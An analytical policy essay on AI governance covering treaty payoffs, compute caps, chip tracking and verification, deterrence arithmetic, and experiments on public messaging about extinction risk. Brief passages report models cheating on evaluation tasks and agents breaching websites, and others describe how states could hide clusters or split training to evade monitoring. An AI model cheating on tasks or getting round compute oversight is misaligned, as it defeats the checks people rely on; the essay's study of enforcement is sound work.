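An example with invented numbers helps show why a state might refuse to stop alone. Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to keep training more powerful AI. A state that continues gains 4 from economic and military advantage. For each state that continues, both states also lose 3 from the added danger.

| | B stops | B trains on |
|---|---|---|
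| **A stops** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −3, B gets 1 |
| **A trains on** | A gets 1, B gets −3 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

If B stops, A gets 4 − 3 = 1 by training on and 0 by stopping. If B trains on, A gets 4 − 3 − 3 = −2 by training on and −3 by stopping. A does better by training on in either case, and so does B. Both therefore train on and get −2. An agreement to stop would give each of them 0 instead, a gain of 2. Each would still be tempted to cheat, since it would get 1 by training on secretly while the other stopped, so each would want some way to check on the other.

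If training costs each state 5 rather than 3, A does better by stopping whatever B does, so it has reason to stop without a treaty. If B stops, A gets 4 − 5 = −1 by continuing to train and 0 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 4 − 5 − 5 = −6 by continuing and −5 by stopping.

A state acting alone weighs the benefit of training against the damage to itself, while two states acting together weigh it against the damage to both. If the benefit is 4 and each state's training harms both equally, an agreement improves matters when the damage to each is between 2 and 4. Below 2, both gain by continuing to train, and above 4, each has reason to stop without an agreement. If ten states suffered equally from each one's training, the range would be 0.4 to 4, so a treaty improves on separate decisions in more cases when the harm spreads more widely.

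When the gains and losses from an AI use fall within one country, that country can decide correctly on its own whether to ban it, provided that legislators give both the same weight. Suppose a hiring tool brings a country's employers a gain of 4 and rejected applicants in the same country a loss of 5. Allowing it leaves the country with −1 and banning it leaves 0, whatever the neighbours do. If the applicants' loss were only 3, the country would gain 1 by allowing the tool, and a treaty could not improve on that.

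Real governments would disagree on the numbers. If A puts the harm at 5 and B puts it at 3, A stops, B keeps training, and A suffers a loss of 5 by its own estimate. A therefore still needs to persuade B or bargain with it. This helps explain why Leahy and Alfour would have a country ban superintelligence unilaterally but limit compute only together with others. In the terms of the example, they think superintelligence would harm its own builder more than it would benefit it, but they don't think this of training with large amounts of compute.

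Rivalry also changes the payoffs. Goldstein and Salib (2025), writing in Lawfare, criticise the AI race but accept that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out against an opponent with overwhelming AI-powered forces. If a country that stops while the other trains on loses a further 2, and the loss from training is set at 5, A would get −7 by stopping alone and −6 by training on. It would therefore train on if it expected B to, and stop if it expected B to stop. Neither would gain by cheating if the other stopped, but each would have to trust the other to do so.

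The effect that the AI Futures Project describes instead favors stopping alone. Suppose the harm from training is 3 again, but B's training harms A by only 1.5 once A has stopped, because B has fewer American advances to build on. A then gets −1.5 by stopping and −2 by continuing to train, so it should stop even if B does not.

### How large the harm is and how far it spreads

For a catastrophe, the cost in the example is its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. A loss of 100 has an expected cost of 3 if its probability is 3 per cent, and 5 if its probability is 5 per cent. Two governments that agreed about everything else could therefore disagree about whether they needed a treaty because their estimates of the probability differed by two percentage points, and nobody knows how to estimate it precisely. Experts' estimates differ by much more than that. Kapoor and Narayanan,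 who doubt that AI will escape human control in the way its critics fear, would put the cost low enough for training to be worthwhile. Supporters of a cap think the cost exceeds any possible benefit.

Much of the dispute over the two instruments is therefore about how large the harms are and how far they spread. Someone who thought that all serious AI harms stayed within one country and had a person to blame would see little use for a compute treaty, and few supporters of a treaty think it would help with the harms from hiring tools.

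The incidents of 2026 are better evidence that AI harms cross borders than that they are large. MLex reports that models from OpenAI, an American company, targeted a German website, and LawAI mentions a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Neither Germany nor Australia could have prevented these incidents by regulating its own AI developers. The damage so far has been small. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face breach hurt nobody and cost little, and bases his alarm on what more capable agents with the same faults could do.

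It matters a great deal whether Klonick is right that one company's carelessness was the cause. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes three recent incidents involving models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, one of them during testing by Britain's AI Security Institute. This makes a single badly run laboratory a less likely explanation. Some months before the breach, METR also reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. But these were tests, some with the usual safeguards off, so they show less about models in ordinary use. Similar behaviour with every safeguard in place would be much stronger evidence for those who fear loss of control.

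Amodei's forecast of a swarm able to take over the internet runs to September 2027, which allows a rough check on the rest of his argument. If far more capable models have caused only minor breaches by then, his estimate of the danger should fall, unless companies have become much better at containing the models. Outsiders can judge this only if they hear about breaches and near misses, and companies still decide for themselves whether to report many of them.

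## Whether the limits can be measured and enforced

Companies decide for themselves which incidents to report, so a government that wants to limit AI needs something it can measure without their help. Supporters of a cap propose training compute. Their plan works only if compute is a reasonably good indicator of danger and inspectors can find the relevant chips.

### How well compute tracks ability

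As developers increase compute, data and parameters together, a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, points out that practical abilities improve less evenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply until their training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then their scores rose sharply. The article recommends using a compute threshold to pick out models for closer examination. A cap goes further, because it prohibits models before anyone has examined them.

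Developers can also make a model more capable with little extra training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original run. For gpt-oss-120B, 1 per cent is 5 × 10²² FLOP, which the draft treaty would allow with permission. Another method is distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, its teacher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities and needed 3 per cent of the compute. A cap would stop developers from training larger teachers, but the existing ones would remain.

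A trained model can also do better if it uses more computation on each question, either to reason at length or to attempt a problem many times so that the developer's software can keep the best answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in a model used this way. No existing legal threshold counts this extra computation. Barnett (2026) offers some reassurance in *The Closing Window*, arguing that if a model needed a great deal of it to become dangerous, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those.

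### What a fixed cap would allow after two years

Better algorithms and data also let developers match an older model's performance with less compute each year. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, then in two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what a run of g² × 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today.

The newest estimate of g is in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). He pools four earlier estimates into a growth rate of 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of e^0.92 ≈ 2.5 a year. But he gives most weight to the cost of running models, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training them. For training, Epoch AI's best guess in 2026 was about tenfold a year, including post-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Scher works, found 16-fold to 60-fold gains among models released between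 2023 and 2025 and forecast about 20-fold for the following year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain (range) | What a 10²⁴ run could match after two years, in today's FLOP (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× (1.5× to 7.5×) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ (2.3 × 10²⁴ to 5.7 × 10²⁵) |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | 10²⁶ (4 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁷) |
| MIRI | 20× (2× to 200×) | 4 × 10²⁶ (4 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁸) |

At Tadepalli's rate, developers who obeyed the cap for two years would be slightly ahead of gpt-oss-120B. At Epoch AI's rate, they could match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest training runs had probably exceeded by February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In that case, the cap would have held the leading companies back by a few years at most.

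These estimates are weak. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about tenfold, but its individual values ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and it calls its method "quite unreliable". A cap might also slow these gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured progress to a change in network design that helps mainly in large training runs. In runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of better algorithms may have brought a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. If that pattern holds at the scale of today's models, developers limited to runs below 10²⁴ FLOP would gain less each year than the table suggests. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this is a long extrapolation, and Epoch AI attributes much of the recent progress to better training data.

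### Lower caps and restrictions on research

Supporters of a treaty reply that it could lower the cap as methods improve and restrict the research that improves them. Lowering the cap would soon make inspection harder. If methods improved tenfold a year, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP within two years to rule out the same models. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, reach 10²² in about a week. If methods improved 2.5-fold a year, the cap would fall to about 1.6 × 10²³, and the same cluster would need 116 days. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall too. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, accepts that control through compute would probably become infeasible if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

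So the restrictions on research matter more, because they act on the yearly gain itself. Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. He suggests interviewing the few people who can advance the frontier, a measure also included in the draft treaty, and he thinks a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But some could move to countries outside the agreement, and a state that keeps inspectors out of military data centres would probably keep them out of classified research too.

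Restricting researchers achieves much less if AI can do the research. Tadepalli models this case with no growth in computing hardware or in the number of human researchers. AI progress becomes self-sustaining and accelerates in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns against reading that as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. His model also ignores any shortage of compute for training or experiments, which a cap would create. The result still strengthens the case for limiting the running of existing models as well as training.

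### A ban defined by its outcome

Governments could avoid counting FLOP by banning superintelligence directly, as the Sanders and Casar bill would. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (Hernandez, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a lawyer's argument that such a ban would be hard to enforce. Campaigners often define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as whatever AI could lead to human extinction. A law that applies only once that outcome has happened would come too late, because nobody would be left to enforce it.

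Courts already work with vague distinctions, such as the one between murder and manslaughter. Hernandez replies that society can survive a court's mistake about one death. She also expects a ban on AGI to resemble the EU's AI Act, which would mean fining companies after the event without stopping them from building a system internally. She expects that companies would go as close to the line as their lawyers allowed, as multinationals do with tax, and might avoid 80 per cent of what the law intended.

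Her model is nuclear law, which forbids measurable steps towards a weapon. Inspectors watch for 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of highly enriched uranium, and export rules cover missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. For AI she suggests, for example, banning systems that can copy themselves without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive systematically. She expects that without such definitions policymakers will fall back on compute caps, which company lawyers will then learn to get round.

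Under her alternative, testers can find out whether a system copies itself only after somebody has built it, which is why Al Ramiah and her colleagues preferred compute. The draft treaty avoids this problem by treating any breach of its FLOP limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. That trigger is measurable but much less secure than the nuclear one. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb requires, but the compute required for superintelligence is less certain and shrinks every year.

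### Finding the chips

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, enforcing any cap requires inspectors to bring new chips into a monitored system, find existing chips that are hidden, and make sure that monitored chips obey the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as caps get lower.

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies make them, their memory or the machines that print them. A registry could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre, and Ansari thinks engineers could build one soon without new science. They could also check a chip's location remotely. Several dozen servers around the world would send the chip coded requests and time its replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip in Shenzhen could not reply to a server in Texas as quickly as one in Dallas could. The software version of this check would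 cost less than $1 million over several years.

Existing chips are harder to track. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If all of these were H100s in one place, they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days, but the site would need about as much power as a large city and would be very hard to hide.

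Satellites are good at finding large data centres. One classifier of satellite images detected every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, which is about the power 10,000 H100s draw, and missed every smaller one. Large sites need cooling towers or big water chillers, which look odd on a small building. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's account of smaller sites and the time each would need, at full speed, to exceed the proposed caps.

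| Hidden cluster | What an outsider sees | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days | 3.2 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling towers on a small building | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |

Satellites could help enforce a training cap of 10²⁷ operations now, because breaking it within a year would take about 32,000 H100s. They would be of little use for a cap of 10²⁴, which a developer could break with a cluster that looks like a hotel's air conditioning. If training efficiency improved tenfold each year, a cap of 10²⁷ would have to fall to 10²⁴ within three years to rule out the same models.

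These figures also assume that nobody tries to hide sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be hard to hide. Spies and whistleblowers might find sites that satellites miss.

Someone evading the limits might also split one training run across many small sites. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one of these projects, the machines exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces, though a skilled adversary might disguise that traffic.

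### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to determine whether the chips are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. In April 2026, Ansari rated twenty mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are generally the least mature.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Available | Labour-intensive, and no continuous watch |
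| Software that recognises training from power and network use | Available where operators cooperate | Little testing against deliberate disguise |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Misses chips already smuggled |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term | Weaker if the owner tampers with the chip |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Needs research | No protocol both secure and efficient |
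| Joint approval by several governments before a run can start | Speculative | No prototype |

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspectors would be enough. American and Chinese auditors would work inside each other's leading companies, with access to the buildings and read-only access to messages, code and records of computing jobs. Most AI companies already log this information for their own purposes. Critics object that auditors would learn trade secrets, but the article answers that spies can steal those anyway. As a precedent, it cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

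That precedent helps with declared sites. In the LessWrong discussion of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a commenter objected that inspectors would not see a classified project and that national security agencies would resist giving up an advantage. Inspecting companies therefore does not remove the need to account for chips.

AI training can be recognised from outside the chip when nobody is trying to hide it. Classifiers have identified it with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power draw and network traffic. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists how compute is divided between training and running models among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more doubtful. To be confident that chips described as running models were not also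 training them, its author would want, for example, proof that accounts for more than 95 per cent of the computation, or memory wipes every few minutes to destroy the progress of any secret training run. The author knew of no prototype that met either standard.

Engineers have proposed building enforcement into the chip. In one design, thousands of tiny security circuits each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and the chip stops working unless a regulator renews the allowance with a signed code. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100. Nobody has built them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to spread widely, so if work began now, they would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed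 them for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's software.

A state with a good laboratory could defeat the protection on a single chip. Ansari doubts it could do so to thousands, and thinks it would be enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors could find. A hidden flaw inserted at the factory would be more serious, because it would affect every chip in a production run. Importing countries also have reason to reject an off-switch that Washington could control.

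Under the proposals for proof of training, a developer would save snapshots of the model as it trained, with a record of the data used. Inspectors would pick some stretches of training at random, repeat the computation and check that the result matched the next snapshot. This can expose a false account of a declared run, but to detect undeclared runs, inspectors would also need to know what every chip had been used for.

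As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten, like the draft treaty, propose switching off chips that inspectors cannot verify. This would work with today's technology, but on a large scale it would also shut down the hospital software and translation services that run on the same chips.

### Developments that could remove the option

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make restraint harder and rates how easily governments could reverse each. He rates four as reversible, including states' refusal to admit inspectors and their unwillingness to punish cheating. Six would be difficult to reverse, among them the spread of untracked chips and of chip factories. Five would be almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, the discovery of a much more efficient way to build AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release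 of one that can survive on its own.

Training a dangerous model makes limits harder to enforce even if its owner locks the model away. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but a single small cluster can run it. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, small enough for a portable drive, and training leaves many copies. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy survived, so inspectors would have to watch small clusters too.

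Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and Barnett concludes that governments should act before that becomes clear. That reasoning could justify acting at any time, but the steps he proposes for now are modest compared with a cap. He recommends locating existing chips, fitting new ones with location checks, limiting exports of chip-making machines and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. These steps would help to slow or steer AI as well as stop it. They would also strengthen the few companies that rent out computing power.

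### How likely a cheat must be to get caught

In the earlier example, a state gains 1 by training secretly while the other state stops. Suppose that getting caught costs it 5, through sanctions or the collapse of the agreement, and that it keeps the gain either way. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is worth

1 − 5p

on average. That is 0.5 when p is 10 per cent and −0.5 when p is 30 per cent. It reaches zero at 20 per cent, so the state has reason to comply if its chance of getting caught is above one in five. Inspectors do not have to be certain of finding a cheat.

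The required chance of detection is the gain divided by the penalty, and both are open to dispute. A government that valued secret training at 4 would comply only if the chance of detection exceeded 80 per cent. If it valued secret training at more than 5, no inspection could deter it. If the other parties imposed the penalty only half the time, the expected penalty would fall to 2.5 and the required chance would double to 40 per cent. The draft treaty's penalties lack credibility because the United States and China could each block them in the council. False alarms also weaken deterrence, since they punish states that comply. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability q, p has to exceed q by more than 20 percentage points. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

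The longer a secret site exists, the more likely inspectors are to find it. A 2 per cent chance of discovery each month adds up to 22 per cent over a year, and the owner has to hide the site during construction as well as operation. But nobody has measured the chance of detecting a real attempt by a state to hide one, so the example shows only the monthly rate inspectors would need to reach 22 per cent in a year.

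### The record of rules on use

A rule on use deters in the same way, when the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Under the EU's ban on nudification, a small service with yearly sales of €2 million faces a fine of at most €140,000. At a 20 per cent profit margin it earns €400,000, so the fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. To stop such a service, authorities have to take it offline or cut off its payments. By contrast, if leaving out safeguards raised a large company's income by 0.5 per cent of turnover, a fine of 7 per cent of turnover would deter it at any chance of detection above about 7 per cent.

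Even large fines can fail against a foreign company. Clearview AI, an American firm, built a database of faces from photographs on the internet, a practice that the AI Act now bans. The data protection authorities of France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022. The Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024, remarking that the earlier fines did not seem to have changed the company's conduct.

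Whether platforms remove deepfakes depends heavily on what the law requires of them. In 2024 researchers at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported them all. Within 25 hours, X removed the 25 reported as copyright violations. After three weeks, it had removed none of the 25 reported as nudity without consent. Under American copyright law, a platform that ignores copyright notices can be held liable, and at the time no federal law did the same for intimate images posted without consent. The TAKE IT DOWN Act now gives platforms 48 hours to remove them.

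Users can easily evade national age checks by hiding their location. When Britain began to require the checks on pornography sites in July 2025, Proton, which sells software that does this, reported that hourly sign-ups in Britain had risen by more than 1,400 per cent. The figure does not measure what share of users evaded the checks, or how many of those who did were children. The same software would let users evade a national age limit on chatbots.

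People have therefore often evaded rules on AI use, but no government has tried to enforce a compute cap. Enforcing a cap would mean watching fewer people, because a few dozen organisations can train a leading model, while millions of people can make a deepfake. However, deepfake victims often complain to the authorities, and nobody outside a secret training run would notice it.

Evasion could also do far more harm under a cap than under national restrictions on use. If superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a cap believe, a cap that nine in ten developers obey delays the danger only until the tenth catches up. That could take several years if the tenth has few chips, but very little time if it is a government with a hidden data centre.

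## What experiments show about messages on current harms and extinction

A compute cap would need inspectors with unusual powers, and legislatures are unlikely to grant those powers without strong political demand. Campaigners therefore argue about which warnings move the public. Some think talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, and others think it fails to move them. Researchers have tested both claims, mostly in online surveys.

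### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 American and 1,500 British. They pre-registered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting data. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about catastrophic risks from AI. Other groups read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in content.

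The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms did not fall, and in the first study they rose by 0.18.

The only real sign that catastrophe headlines distract people from immediate harms came in the second study, where people who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third study. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so even if the headlines had no effect, about three would have looked significant by chance before correction.

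In the third study, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones but rated the two about equal in impact. Anyone who took extinction literally would surely rate its impact higher than that of biased software, so some participants may have pictured something milder.

The experiments measure how a few minutes of reading changes an individual's worries. A person can worry about two problems at once more easily than a parliamentary committee can draft two bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the similar point that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether distraction affects political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

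### Which warnings make people willing to act

People can also worry about a danger and do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues looked for messages that would get people to sign a petition or contact their local representative. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public over AI.

In October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. A message scored above zero if people picked it as the most compelling more often than as the least. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. The paper's abstract puts it last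 in every demographic group, but the detailed results place it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks the messages against each other, so one has to come last even if all 18 would have moved people. The test therefore cannot show how many people an extinction warning would mobilise. Participants also only judged which messages were compelling, and people are bad at predicting their own reactions. In a climate study described in LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people said gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but when the researchers tried the messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones worked better.

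In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Over a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. These figures come from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder who wants campaigners to talk less about extinction.

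The post does not explain how the lab built the index. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the most effective message at 100 and scaled the others against it. If so, the scores show the relative effects of the messages but not their size. The index would look the same whether the environmental text raised willingness to act by 20 percentage points and the extinction text by 2.8, or the two texts raised it by only 2 and 0.28 points. The result would be much more useful to campaigners in the first case, because in the second no text has much effect.

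The petition is better evidence because signing is an act. But the post gives only the overall share who signed, which does not reveal which text persuaded them. The differences between texts would also have to be fairly large to show up. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors support research projects, the lab planned eight groups. If it kept to eight, each had about 433 people, and with a quarter of them signing, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is

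1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 433) ≈ 0.058

or nearly six percentage points.

The British and American results differ less than they seem to. Environmental harm was not among the six American themes, so nobody knows whether it would have beaten jobs there. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. This may help explain the middling British score for job loss. Timing also matters, since anger about child safety surged in the British participants' written answers during the worst week of the Grok scandal.

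### Why extinction may be a weak message

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological barriers. People defend themselves against reminders of death by playing down the message or clinging to what they already believe. They also underestimate exponential growth. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it grows about 410-fold in four years, but someone who added the first year's increase each year would expect 15-fold growth. Finally, people remember and respond to information better when it relates to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

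All three effects are well known in other fields, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI. Their other evidence is search data. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Search data can't show why people looked something up or whether they did anything afterwards.

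*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a counterexample because it did influence opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that audiences knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, the barrier is a lack of familiar examples, which real incidents could supply. All the tests described so far predate the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, so their results may already be out of date.

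The way a story is told matters too. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than statistical ones, apparently because readers found them more vivid, and extinction has no single victim to describe. However, Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style. One of their weakest messages was a first-person line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real.

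Other research suggests that longer explanations can persuade people. In a pilot study by Wilson, participants read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards 52 per cent were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 per cent were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Live events mostly attract people who already agree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event. Beforehand, 93 per cent agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96 per cent did, a gain of two or three people, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

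### What the opinion polls add

Agreement is also common outside such audiences. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 per cent agreed with the same statement about extinction. But it is easy to agree with a statement, and when the Seismic Foundation asked about important problems, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. This is probably why extinction can do well in a poll that asks for agreement and badly in a test that makes people choose.

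The LessWrong post also says the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues cite the foundation's 2025 report as showing that concern has held steady at around 60 per cent. The foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, so the 67 per cent probably came from someone else's earlier survey. The 67 and 36 per cent figures are comparable only if both surveys asked the same question in the same countries. For example, a question that lets people choose their main worries from a list usually gives lower figures than one that asks about each worry separately. Unless the questions matched, the fall is poor evidence that warnings about extinction have backfired.

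Other trends point slightly the other way. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that the share of British adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48 per cent in October 2023 to 52 per cent in June 2026. The question covers every kind of risk, so it does not show how fear of losing control has changed.

The most direct evidence on recent warnings is a British poll that Opinium conducted in autumn 2026, after several AI researchers had spoken publicly about extinction. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four people said the warnings had led them to use AI less or stop. People's explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, and in the King's College survey that June, 42 per cent already limited their use, largely over privacy and security. Even so, the Opinium result is evidence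 against the idea that people simply shut out talk of extinction.

In the same poll, 37 per cent wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and 18 per cent wanted to stop it altogether. That is a combined 55 per cent, but a pause could be a national law, an agreement among companies or a treaty. Support for regulation in general was higher, and LBC reports that 69 per cent wanted more of it and 6 per cent less. In another King's College survey, covered in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development.

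### Which law people would support

None of these results shows whether a person alarmed by deepfakes, job losses or extinction would support restrictions on AI use, rules for developers or a cap on training compute. The table lists the policy questions from each study.

| Study | Participants | Messages | Policy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 in the US and UK | Catastrophe, present harms or benefits | A petition for responsible AI development and, in one study, support for AI policies |
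| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 in the US | Six themes | None about a particular law |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 in the UK | Several harms, including extinction | A petition for AI regulation |
| Wilson | Pilot study | Superintelligence only | Federal regulation in general |

Hoes and Gilardi's article reports effects on beliefs about risk but not on the petition or on support for policies.

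Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether the harm that worries people affects which policy they support. In an experiment, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and measured demand for government intervention and signatures on real Change.org petitions. They found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work. But they studied only AI's economic effects, so they could not compare people worried about jobs with people worried about extinction. *UK Compass*, a report on British opinion, tested five policy messages alongside a survey of 2,774 adults. Such a test can show which policy wins the most support, but not how that support relates to the harm that first alarmed people.

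Nobody has measured what share of the people moved by each text support a compute cap, and the answer could reverse the advice that campaigners draw from these studies. Suppose the Social Change Lab's index is proportional to the number of people each text moves to act, so that the environmental text moves 100 people for every 14 moved by the extinction text. If 60 per cent of those 14 supported a cap, the extinction text would produce 8.4 supporters. The environmental text would produce more only if over 8.4 per cent of the people it moved supported a cap.

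Worry about jobs may lead people to support policies other than restrictions on AI use or limits on training compute. In the King's College survey covered by ITPro, more than half of the public supported guaranteed retraining for displaced workers, and more than half supported a tax on companies that replace workers with AI.

Researchers could test the link directly. They could assign people at random to read about extinction, deepfakes, job losses or data centres, or to read nothing, and then offer everyone the same choice of real petitions: one for a ban on a harmful use, one for audits of developers, one for a halt to data-centre construction and one for an international cap. Suppose 15 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another would sign the petition for a cap. By the usual standards, a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, each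 group would need

7.84 × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900 people.

Five groups would need about 4,500 people, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third study.

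## How the campaign against data centres became a bill to ban superintelligence

By the end of September 2026, opponents of data centres in the United States had helped to stop projects worth at least $260 billion, and in November they won nearly every local vote on the subject. Most of them objected to the effects on electricity bills, water, noise and land rather than to dangerous AI. Senator Sanders took up their cause in March with a bill that would halt construction nationwide and so hold back the country's supply of compute. In September he proposed a ban on superintelligence.

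### Bills, water, noise and land

Common complaints about data centres include higher utility bills, water use, noise, lower property values and the loss of green space, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, an early count by a research firm that tracks the opposition. People complain about bills because a large data centre can require costly additions to the grid, and a utility may charge all its customers for them. A resident quoted in Fortune (2026) said that when a company improves the infrastructure, the cost "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility". Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) cites a projection that data centres will use about 20 per cent of American electricity by 2035, up from just under 6 per cent now.

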